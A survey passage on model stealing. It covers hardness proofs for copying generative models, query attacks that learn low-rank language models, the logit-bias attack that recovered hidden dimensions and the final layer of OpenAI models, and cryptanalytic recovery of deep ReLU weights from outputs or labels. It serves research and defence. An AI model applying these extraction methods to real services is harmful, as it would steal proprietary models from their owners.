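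The proof uses a distribution in d-dimensional space with a single hidden direction v. The samples are Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v they follow another distribution whose low-order moments, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, match those of a Gaussian. A simple example takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian, so an algorithm that uses only averages of degree five or less cannot detect v. The sixth moment does differ, at 9 instead of 15.

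The search gets harder as more moments match. The space contains 2^(d^(1/4)) unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with inner products below d^(−1/4). If the first m moments match, the correlation relative to the Gaussian between the distributions for two of these directions shrinks roughly as d^(−(m+1)/4). As with the parity-like networks of Goel and colleagues, the algorithm can therefore detect only a small fraction of the possible targets with each request, and it needs at least d^(m+1) requests.

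The remaining difficulty is to produce such a distribution with a small network. A step function of one Gaussian input g produces the three-valued example if it jumps at g = −0.967 and g = 0.967. A ReLU network needs enormous weights to imitate a jump, so Chen, Li and Li replace the steps with bumps with sloping sides, each bump made from four ReLUs. They then gradually widen the sides and adjust the bumps' heights according to a differential equation that keeps the moments fixed. The final weights are at most m^O(m), which is polynomial in d if m is about log d/log log d. This is why the theorem has that number of units. A rotation then aligns the unusual coordinate with v.

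The attacker's problem is that it cannot see the noise. If the server let the attacker choose the noise vector, each output coordinate would be a ReLU network with one hidden layer that the attacker could query at chosen inputs, and the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka can copy such a network efficiently. Given the same noise, the copy's output would usually be close to the original's.

### Diffusion models

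Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to samples and fits a network to the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy samples. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and uses the scores to remove it step by step. Earlier work had proved that a generator with accurate scores has small total variation error if the scores vary smoothly enough.

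*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) proves that accurate scores also give an evaluator, which estimates the density to within a small relative error at all but a small fraction of points. If such an evaluator is hard to learn for a class of distributions, then the scores are also hard to learn, provided they vary smoothly.

Chewi and colleagues applied this to mixtures of Gaussians in d dimensions. For any constant c > 0, if learning with errors (LWE) is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the scores of all mixtures with d^c components to within a root-mean-square error of about 1/√(d·log d). The hard mixtures consist of thin parallel layers perpendicular to a secret direction, much like the distributions of Chen, Li and Li. Chewi and colleagues left open whether learning a generator for these mixtures is also hard, since a generator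 need not use scores.

Diffusion can fail even on a distribution that is trivial to sample. In *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2025), the target is a random matrix uuᵀ, where u is a vector with n entries, of which k are ±1/√k and the rest are 0. Anyone who knows this form can draw u directly. But a diffusion model has to recover the matrix from noisy versions, and researchers conjecture that at some noise levels no polynomial-time algorithm comes close to the best possible accuracy. Under this conjecture, the paper shows that some denoisers are almost as accurate as any efficient one but still generate samples with entirely the wrong distribution. So does every near-optimal efficient denoiser that gives suitable answers on pure noise and doesn't change too sharply with its input. More training data would not help, because the obstacle is the time needed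 to compute the denoiser, but an attacker can still copy the source by some other method.

Montanari and Vu measure the error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the copy's samples would have to move to reproduce the target distribution. This measure is less strict than total variation. If a copy shifts every point of a coarse grid by a millionth, its total variation distance from the original is 1, but its Wasserstein distance is a millionth.

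### Knowing the parameters and still being unable to sample

Risteski and Vuong proved hardness for an attacker who has both samples and the model's exact parameters. They studied Ising models, which give a vector x of 1s and −1s a probability proportional to

exp(½·x·Jx + h·x),

for a matrix J and a vector h. Their construction encodes the verification step of a signature scheme in J and h, so that almost every sample contains a message with a valid signature. The owner can generate samples with the secret signing key, but an attacker who produced one with a new message would have forged a signature. Any efficient copy must therefore almost always repeat a message from its training samples or produce an output that the real model almost never gives. Unlike with the PRF source, anyone with the public key can detect the failure.

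The proof assumes that the computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in the signature scheme's groups. It measures success by total variation distance with the training samples held fixed, so a learner that only replays them fails. The parameters are easy to learn from samples. As in Naor's class, it is then easy to compute how much more likely one output is than another, but sampling is still hard.

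Efficient algorithms can learn to sample when the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J differ by less than 1. For any constant γ > 1, however close to 1, Risteski and Vuong construct hard models where the difference is at most γ.

| Source of the samples | What is hard to learn | Assumption | Measure of error | Result by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRF pairs | Generator and evaluator | One-way functions exist | KL divergence | Kearns and colleagues |
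| Probabilistic automata | Evaluator | Noisy parity is hard | KL divergence | Kearns and colleagues |
| One-hidden-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian noise | Any copy, for SQ algorithms | – | Total variation; also Wasserstein | Chen, Li and Li |
| Mixtures of d^c Gaussians | Scores and evaluator | LWE | Mean squared error of scores; relative error of densities | Chewi and colleagues |
| Sparse matrices uuᵀ | Diffusion sampler with a well-behaved, near-optimal denoiser | Conjectured limit on efficient denoising | Wasserstein-1 | Montanari and Vu |
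| Ising models past the eigenvalue boundary | Generator, even with known parameters | Computational Diffie–Hellman | Total variation | Risteski and Vuong |

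## Language models queried by prompt: low rank and visible reasoning steps

An attacker who sees only finished samples cannot efficiently learn some generative models. An attacker who can prompt a language model has more access, because they choose how the text begins. In a conditional query, the attacker fixes a prefix, and the server returns either a random continuation or the probabilities of the next token.

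Conditional queries make the hidden Markov model that encodes a noisy parity easy to copy. To test whether a position belongs to the secret set, the attacker sends a prefix whose only 1 is in that position and looks at the parity bit that follows. With 100 positions and a 10% noise rate, repeating each query 21 times and taking the majority answer finds the whole set in 2,100 queries, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of any mistake. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, start from this trick and ask whether conditional queries make every hidden Markov model learnable.

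### The rank of a sequence distribution

The method relies on a property of the distribution called rank. For each length t, there is a matrix with a row for every history of t symbols and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that future given that history. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be written as linear combinations. The rank of the distribution is the largest matrix rank over all t.

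Suppose a source emits a, b or c and then flips a coin twice. After a, it uses a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and after b, one that lands heads 20% of the time. After c, it secretly picks one of these two coins at random and uses it for both flips.

| History | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| b | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| c | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

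Row c is the average of the other two, so the rank is 2. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, because the history affects the future only through the probabilities of the S states. The full matrix is exponentially large, but an attacker needs only a few of its rows.

The attack of Kakade and colleagues generalizes L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning automata. The attacker keeps a small basis of histories for each length and writes other rows as combinations of the basis rows, whereas L* merges strings with equal rows. The attacker extends each basis history by each possible next symbol and solves for the coefficients that express the result in the basis for the next length. These coefficients are enough to compute the probability of any sequence, one symbol at a time. The attacker then tests the copy on sampled sequences and uses any wrong prediction to find a new history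 for the basis.

If the server returns exact conditional probabilities, this method learns every distribution of rank r over binary sequences in time polynomial in r, the sequence length and 1/ε. If the server returns only sampled continuations, the coefficients contain errors, which can multiply from one symbol to the next. For this case, Kakade and colleagues needed a further condition they call high fidelity, which roughly means that the independent directions in the matrix are clearly visible in samples. Noisy parity has high fidelity, but some hidden Markov models have exponentially low fidelity.

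### Stopping the errors from multiplying

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, removed the fidelity condition. Their algorithm chooses the basis more carefully, using a barycentric spanner, which is a set of rows from which every other row can be built with coefficients between −1 and 1. A matrix of rank S always has one with S rows. In the coin example, a and b form such a set, because c is ½a + ½b. Rows a and c would also be a valid basis, but b would then be 2c − a, and any error in c would double. Doubling at each of 20 steps would multiply an error by about a million.

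Even with small coefficients, S small errors can add up to a larger one at every step. So each time the copy generates a symbol, it also solves a convex optimization problem to replace its current estimate of the future with the distribution with bounded coefficients that is closest in KL divergence. This projection doesn't move the estimate further from the truth, so errors add up over the sequence instead of multiplying.

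The result covers every distribution of rank S over sequences of length T from an alphabet of O symbols. With probability at least 1 − η, the attacker obtains a copy within total variation distance η of the target. The running time and the number of conditional queries are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The copy can generate any number of samples without further queries.

### The last layer of a commercial model

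Hidden Markov models are too simple to write meaningful text, and a transformer's probabilities are not guaranteed to have low rank. However, its logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities, have low rank in one respect. The model converts the prompt into a vector of h numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. In the first LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every vector of 32,000 logits is a linear combination of the same h columns of W.

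In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to measure h from outside. The attacker sends slightly more than h random prompts, stacks the logit vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the h-th. For an open model with 2,048 dimensions, the method returned 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, it returned 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

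The same matrix determines W up to right-multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. Logits alone cannot resolve this ambiguity, because replacing W with WG and the hidden vector g with G⁻¹g leaves every logit unchanged.

Commercial servers did not return all the logits. OpenAI's server returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add the same large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five alongside the token that was already first. Subtracting the first token's log probability and the bias from a boosted token's log probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original logits. Each query therefore gives four logits relative to the same reference token.

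Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of finding W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct. After advance warning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the log probabilities does not stop the attack if users can still set biases, because the attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the top answer and find the switching point by bisection, as with a linear classifier that returns only labels. The best version of this method takes about 3.7 queries per logit, compared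 with a quarter of a query when the log probabilities are visible. All the attacks in the paper need the bias setting, so removing it stops them.

W is only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue to the layers below it, which are not linear.

### Low rank over longer continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a matrix of logits that covers tokens beyond the next one. Its rows are again histories. Each column pairs a future f with one candidate for the token after it, and the entry is that token's logit given the history followed by f. They shift the logits to average zero over the vocabulary.

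In the coin example, the shifted logit for heads is half the logarithm of the odds. It is always 0.69 after a and always −0.69 after b. After c, it is 0 for the first flip, then 0.38 if that flip was heads and −0.38 if it was tails. The rank is again 2, but now row b is −1 times row a, and row c is linearly independent of both.

The low rank of the last layer does not imply low rank here. The hidden vector could change in an unrelated way for every pair of history and future, which would make the rank exponential in the sequence length. Whether it does is an empirical question.

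Golowich and colleagues built such matrices for OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and keeping 50 candidate tokens per future. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α slightly above ½ for most of the matrices. When α is above ½, for any given relative error, some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix grows. When α is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix. α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b but 0.374 for an untrained OLMo model, so the structure comes from training.

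They also used the low-rank structure to generate text. They took 50 Wikipedia fragments and wrote each fragment's row as a combination of rows for scrambled, meaningless prompts. They then continued each fragment for 15 tokens by querying only the scrambled prompts and combining their logits with the same coefficients. The next-token probabilities were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. However, finding the coefficients required querying the model on the original fragment.

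A model of exact logit rank d is equivalent to a simple recurrent machine whose state is a vector of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and a softmax of a linear function of the state gives the next-token probabilities. Even rank 2 is enough to encode noisy parities, so these models are hard to learn from samples. But an attacker who can request the next-token logits after any prefix can learn them in polynomial time.

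Real models have low logit rank only approximately. In December 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an efficient attack still exists if the approximation is good enough on average. In outline, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Sample many histories of each length and choose a spanner, comparing the histories only on a short list of futures.
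2. Sample a sequence from the target. At each position, use linear programming to find coefficients, none larger than 2 in absolute value, that are consistent with the whole sequence so far.
3. Check the resulting predictions on freshly sampled futures.
4. If a prediction fails on some future, add that future to the list and start again. If none fails over many sequences, stop.

Each added future reveals a direction the list did not cover. There are only d directions, so the attacker adds about d futures per position, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker solves for all the coefficients together instead of using Liu and Moitra's projection, which is no longer a convex problem when the combinations are of logits.

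The theorem assumes that the best approximation of rank d has an average error of at most 1/d^C for some large constant C. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Golowich and colleagues measured a decay of about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. This decay is too slow for the theorem to give a useful guarantee for that model. Golowich and colleagues still regard the theorem as the first learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. A simplified version of the algorithm also works to some extent on TinyStories-8M, a very small language model. For example, the rank-4,000 copy generated text about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

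### Learning from answers and from reasoning steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares a learner who sees these steps with one who sees only prompts and final answers. In the paper's framework, a fixed function reads the sequence so far and appends one token. It does this T times, and the last token is the answer.

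The function can be as simple as one threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the most recent bits is at least 0. Take a neuron with seven weights, w₁ to w₇, where w₁ applies to the latest bit:

−2, 1, 1, 1, 1, −2, −1.

To process two bits x₁ and x₂, the neuron starts from the sequence 1, 0, x₁, 0, x₂, 0. If both bits are 1, the first weighted sum is w₂ + w₄ + w₆ = 0, so the neuron appends a 1. That shifts every earlier bit to the next weight. The second sum is w₁ + w₃ + w₅ + w₇ = −1, so the neuron appends a 0. The first step computes x₁ AND x₂, and the second computes their parity, which no single threshold neuron can compute in one step.

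A learner who sees both steps obtains two linear inequalities in the unknown weights:

w₂ + w₄ + w₆ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₃ + w₅ + w₇ < 0.

Each additional trace adds inequalities, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. A learner who sees only the final 0 does not know the bit before it. If that bit was 1, the inequalities above hold, but if it was 0, the first inequality is reversed and w₁ drops out of the second. With 20 steps, each example has 2^19 possible hidden traces, so linear programming no longer applies directly.

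Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed to learn repeated threshold neurons from final answers does not have to grow with the number of steps. But if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can do this learning. Their proof uses one repeated neuron to simulate a whole circuit. For a circuit with s gates in L layers, the construction needs on the order of s^L weights and steps, which is polynomial only if L is fixed.

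In October 2026, *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* reduced the number of steps to the order of s², whatever the depth. The neuron reuses its weights at every step, so a value produced at step 2 and needed at step 5 passes through the same weight, w₃, as a value produced at step 4 and needed at step 7. If the circuit gives these two connections different weights, w₃ cannot match both. The paper avoids this conflict by scheduling the gates at steps whose pairwise differences are all distinct, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, and having the neuron output 0 at the steps in between.

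One neuron, applied repeatedly, can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation, including a pseudorandom function, with polynomially many weights and steps. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons from random inputs and their final answers, although learning them from complete traces remains easy. The proof does not cover chosen queries, because the neuron computes the pseudorandom function only on correctly encoded inputs and an attacker could also send malformed ones, just as an attacker could with the automata that decrypt repeated ciphertexts.

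The paper also reports an experiment with complete traces. The researchers recorded all the intermediate values an image classifier computed on 4,000 pictures and trained a single repeated ReLU neuron to reproduce them. Training took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the neuron matched the classifier's label on 99.5% of test images.

### Traces from more than one source

Complete traces may not make learning easy if they come from different reasoners. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied two repeated threshold neurons that always reach the same answer by different steps. Each input has a trace from only one neuron, and the learner knows which one. Either neuron's traces would be easy to learn from if they covered all inputs. But the combined data can be hard to learn from, assuming either that certain lattice problems are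 hard for quantum computers or that suitable local pseudorandom generators exist.

In the hard case, the first neuron's reasoning traces are uninformative when the answer is 0, and the second neuron's are uninformative when the answer is 1. The only traces in the data are these uninformative ones. Anyone who knows the answers could write them, so they add no information beyond the answers.

The learner can still fit one copy to each neuron's traces and run both copies on a new input. One of the two traces they produce is very likely to be correct, but no efficient method can reliably identify it.

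Learning can also be hard when each trace comes from a randomly chosen source and carries no label, though this proof applies only when the number of sources grows slowly with the size of the problem. Learning would be easy again if the learner could pick out the traces of any one source.

A learner who can request traces does better. Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with many inputs and their final answers. In each round, it chooses a small batch and receives traces for the whole batch from one source, which may change between rounds. It trains a weak predictor on each batch and combines the predictors by boosting. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, and the batch size does not depend on ε.

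## Attacks that recover the weights of trained deep networks

Cryptographers have recovered the weights of some trained ReLU networks with three or more hidden layers, although nobody has proved that an efficient attack works on every network of this depth in general position. They treat a network like a block cipher, a type of encryption that also alternates secret linear steps with fixed non-linear ones, and choose inputs that expose one layer at a time.

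### One layer at a time

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published the basic scheme in 2020, for servers that return exact numerical outputs:

1. Find many switching points, which are inputs where some hidden unit turns on or off and the output has a kink.
2. Use each switching point to calculate its unit's weights up to an unknown factor, and group the points that belong to the same unit.
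3. Decide the sign of that factor, which determines the side of the boundary on which the unit is on.
4. Treat the recovered layer's outputs as the inputs to a smaller network, and start again on the next layer.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, restate the formula behind step 2. If x is a switching point of one unit and Δ is a small change to the input, then

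f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ) − 2f(x) = g·|w·FΔ|.

The matrix F maps a small change in the network's input to the resulting change in the current layer's inputs, and the attacker can compute it from the layers already recovered. The vector w holds the unit's unknown weights, and g measures how strongly the unit affects the output near x. The absolute value appears because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. By measuring the left-hand side for enough directions Δ, the attacker can determine w up to a factor.

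One switching point rarely reveals all of a unit's weight vector w, because units in the previous layer that are off output zero. Suppose w = (2, −1, 3). A point where the third input is off might give (−2, 1, ?), and one where the first is off might give (?, 2, −6). Halving the second vector makes the two match in the middle entry, and combining them gives (−2, 1, −3), which is −1 times the true weights. Points from deeper layers rarely give vectors that match like this, so an attacker who knows that the layer has d units keeps the d largest groups of matching points.

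### Why the signs took exponential time

In networks with two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot found the signs of the first layer's units by changing one unit's input at a time. But beyond the first layer, about half the units feeding a layer are off near any input, so the attacker can rarely change one unit's input without changing others. For most networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to search through combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 combinations.

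"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" is best known for extracting a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took under an hour and 2^21.5 (about three million) queries. One of the paper's deeper targets had two hidden layers of 20 units each and only 620 parameters.

In 2023, Isaac Canales-Martínez and others found a way to decide each sign separately. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues explain it with a rough estimate in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The attacker starts at a switching point and moves a little in the direction that affects the unit most. This changes the unit's input by about ε and the input of each of the other d − 1 units in the layer by about ε/√d. The layer's output then moves about ε if the unit is off and about √2·ε if it is on. If the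 later layers respond much like random ones, the network's output also tends to change more on the side where the unit is on. The attacker compares the two sides at many switching points and takes a majority vote for each unit, so a layer of 256 units needs 256 votes instead of a search through 2^256 combinations.

This makes sign recovery take polynomial time, but only by a heuristic argument about how later layers behave. Canales-Martínez and others tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. At this size, they tested only sign recovery and relied on the 2020 method for the rest.

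### Attacks that see only labels

When the server returns only a label, the attacker cannot see kinks in the output. The label changes at a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal. This boundary is flat except for bends where it meets a unit's switching boundary. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can use these bends in place of the kinks.

With three input numbers, two flat pieces of the decision boundary meet at a bend, which is a line in the plane where some unit switches. Two different lines from the same unit determine that plane. One is not enough, because the plane could rotate around it. The same geometry works with more inputs, and the attacker can test whether two bends belong to one unit by checking whether a single hyperplane could contain both.

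To find a unit's sign, the attacker follows the decision boundary in both directions from the bend that the unit causes, until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the first unit is on, because the inputs of later units change faster there. The shorter distance can be on the correct side in only slightly more than half of the comparisons. At 55%, the attacker needs about 900 comparisons for 99% confidence, and at 65%, about 100 are enough. Earlier in 2024, Yi Chen and others had guessed all the signs together, which limited their attack to networks with at most four hidden units.

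Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a network that classifies small colour photographs and has 832 units in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered every sign correctly and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. Calculating the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours.

These times leave out much of a real attack. The researchers read the slope of the decision boundary from inside the network instead of measuring it with queries. For each layer, they assumed they had recovered all the previous layers perfectly. They also skipped grouping about a million bends, which they estimated would take weeks. The experiment shows that each step can work on a trained network, but not how much work an attack by an outsider would take.

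### Units that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues described their attack as polynomial in time and queries, which assumes that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find bends for every unit that matters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper.

A unit that computes h₁ = ReLU(2a + b + 10), where a and b are outputs of the previous layer, is always on because a and b are never negative, so it causes no bends. Some other units do switch, but so rarely that an attacker may never notice. If a unit is off on one random input in a million, only about two in a million random pairs of inputs lie on opposite sides of its boundary.

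Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks (counting the output layer) with 256 units in each hidden layer to classify images of digits and clothing. In each layer, they measured how often the most rarely on unit was on and how often the most rarely off unit was off. Both probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth, in trained networks and in a randomly initialized one. The researchers also collected a million bends and found that a unit's share of them was proportional to how often it switched. An attacker who finds bends from random inputs would therefore need exponentially many queries to recover every unit in a very deep network of this kind.

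An attacker can safely miss a unit that is always off, because its output is always zero. A unit that is always on affects the next layer, so missing it distorts the attacker's estimates of that layer's weights. Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on this distortion. Because an upper bound does not rule out zero error, they argue separately that the error would vanish only by an unlikely coincidence. Their measurements support this argument. When they left out one always-on unit from the ninth layer, the error in the tenth layer's weights stopped shrinking no matter how many bends they added.

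They also propose a repair, which recovers the missing unit from bends caused by the next layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives 3h₁ − h₂, where h₂ is the output of an ordinary unit. Substituting for h₁ gives

6a + 3b − h₂ + 30.

The attacker can calculate a, b and h₂, so enough bends from this unit determine the coefficients up to a common factor. The pair (6, 3) is proportional to the missing weights (2, 1). The copy can pass 2a + b to the next layer without a ReLU and absorb the constant into that layer's bias. If several units are always on, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. Ito and colleagues tested this with 1, 2 and 13 always-on units in a layer and recovered the right combinations almost exactly.

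The repaired copy can be wrong only on inputs that switch a unit it treats as fixed. If there are n such units and each leaves its usual state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is right on at least a fraction 1 − nε. For 100 units and ε = 10^−6, that is 99.99%. The attacker thus avoids the exponential search by accepting approximate extraction, with the error measured on the distribution used for the attack. The copy can still fail on unusual inputs that switch one of these units.

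### Attacks without access to the inside

Carlini and colleagues later added to their paper a full attack that uses only labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo point out that the attack's target was artificial. It has three hidden layers of 32 units, with weight vectors at right angles to one another and biases adjusted so that every hidden unit is on for about half of the sampled inputs. It therefore has none of the rarely switching units at issue, so extracting it does not answer the objection.

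Other work has sped up individual steps. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) grouped bends much faster. Each bend has two directions perpendicular to the decision boundary, one for each side. If two bends come from the same unit, a combination of either bend's two directions gives that unit's weight vector, so the four directions are linearly dependent. Checking four vectors is much faster than checking the roughly 2d vectors that Carlini and colleagues used. In a second method, Chen and colleagues calculate an approximate weight vector once for each bend and compare these vectors directly. For 2,000 bends, this reduced the grouping time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

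Chen and colleagues used these methods, without inside access, to attack a trained digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units each. They recovered the first two layers up to sign, and 26 of the 64 units in the third. They also attacked the architecture with 935,370 parameters, recovering the first layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second, again up to sign, but they still used inside information to find the bends.

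*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* introduces a way to decide signs without extra queries. A unit's weights contribute to the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary only on the side of a bend where the unit is on. The direction on that side therefore tends to align more strongly with the unit's weight vector, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. The method corrects for distortion by earlier layers and for similarities among the units' weights, then compares the two sides over many bends. When the researchers supplied the other information without error, the method correctly found 506 of 510 signs in a trained network with five hidden layers, using 50 bends per unit. Following the boundary from the same bends gave only 337 correct signs.

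The paper combines this method with the repair for always-on units, which it adapts to recover another kind of missing weight. *Navigating the Deep*, an earlier end-to-end attack that used numerical outputs, had found pairs of units in neighbouring layers that can be on at the same time, but the first is never on at the points where the second switches. The second unit's switching points therefore don't reveal the weight between them. The next layer's bends can reveal it, for the same reason that they reveal an always-on unit.

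To the researchers' knowledge, the combined attack was the first to extract trained, fully connected deep ReLU networks completely from labels alone. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The target networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except a few that were active for at most 1% of inputs. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

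| Attack | Server returns | Hidden layers | Queries | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Numbers | 1 of 128 units | 3 million | Whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and others, 2023 | Numbers | 8 of 256 | – | Signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | – | All hidden units, with inside information |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 of 64 | 4.9 billion for the third layer | Two layers and part of a third, without signs |
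| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026 | Labels | 4 of 16 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement on labels |
| The same | Labels | 6 of 16 | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement on labels |

The agreement figures come from 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, so they do not measure how well the copies classify real images of digits or clothes. The attack had recovered all 64 hidden units of the network with the lowest agreement, which suggests that numerical errors caused the disagreements.

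These successes do not settle whether label-only extraction is efficient. The networks had at most six hidden layers and no always-on units that the researchers could detect, whereas the exponential trend appeared in networks with 20 layers. That trend was measured on two data sets, and nobody has proved that training must produce it. It also does not rule out better search methods, because the lower rate of discovery applies to attackers who start from random inputs, and the September attack already searches deliberately for regions where a rarely active unit turns on. The hidden-string networks are already proof that no attack can efficiently make exact copies of every network with two hidden layers. It is still unknown whether ordinary deep networks can be copied approximately from labels in polynomial time. The repair by Ito and colleagues is the best reason so far to expect that many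 can.

### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. This sharing helps the attacker because bends from units at different positions give information about the same kernel. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, complicates the attack by adding switching points where two values tie for the largest. At such a tie, the kernel gives equal results on two patches of the image, and the bias cancels, which leaves another linear equation in the kernel's weights.

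Chen and colleagues used these facts to recover the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from its predicted labels alone. The layers have 2,550 weights, and the attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries. No parameter was off by more than 2^−36. An earlier attack on the same layers, which had access to numerical outputs, used about a thirteenth as many queries.

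All these attacks assume the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption for fully connected networks that return numerical outputs. Their attacker guesses a layer's width and begins to recover the next layer. If the guess is 7 units and the layer has 5, every weight vector recovered for the next layer ends in two zeros, because nothing depends on the two nonexistent units. The attacker recognizes the last hidden layer by checking the factor g in the formula for switching points. Because g depends on which units in later layers are on, it stays constant for each unit in the last hidden layer.

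An attacker can infer a convolutional network's architecture from its recovered weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, use the fact that each unit responds to only a small patch of its input. The patch size gives the kernel size, the spacing between patches gives the stride, and the number of distinct kernels gives the number of output channels. The method works with either labels or numerical outputs, because both kinds of attack recover weight vectors of the same form. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested with only a few additional queries, so keeping the architecture secret is a weak defence against an attacker who can already recover the weights.

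### Precision and scale

Errors in one layer carry over into the next, because the attacker uses the recovered weights to calculate the matrix F. In Chen and colleagues' attack on the network with 64 units per layer, the largest error in a parameter grew from 2^−44 in the first layer to 2^−41 in the second and 2^−36 in the third. Carlini and colleagues note that using more digits in the attacker's arithmetic reduces such errors very quickly and takes only modestly more time. But the owner decides how precisely the server evaluates the network, and rounding there can shift or hide the bends that the attacker needs to locate. Like the attacks on one hidden layer, these attacks also need a server that accepts arbitrary real vectors.

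The number of queries is a more immediate obstacle. The networks with six hidden layers of 16 units have about 14,000 parameters, so 106 billion queries is about 7.5 million per parameter. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 12 per parameter for networks with one hidden layer and numerical outputs. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the same price as in the nine-cent attack on linear classifiers, extracting one of these small networks from its labels would cost more than ten million dollars.

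## Why hardness proofs do not protect trained models

A hardness theorem proves that no efficient method can copy every member of a class. But it gives a company little reason to think that the particular network it trained is hard to copy.

### Training does not produce secret keys

In the hardness proofs for chosen queries, the hard networks compute a pseudorandom function (PRF), and their designer sets the weights using a random key. Ordinary training could not have found those weights from inputs and outputs alone, because the training procedure would then be an efficient attack on the PRF.

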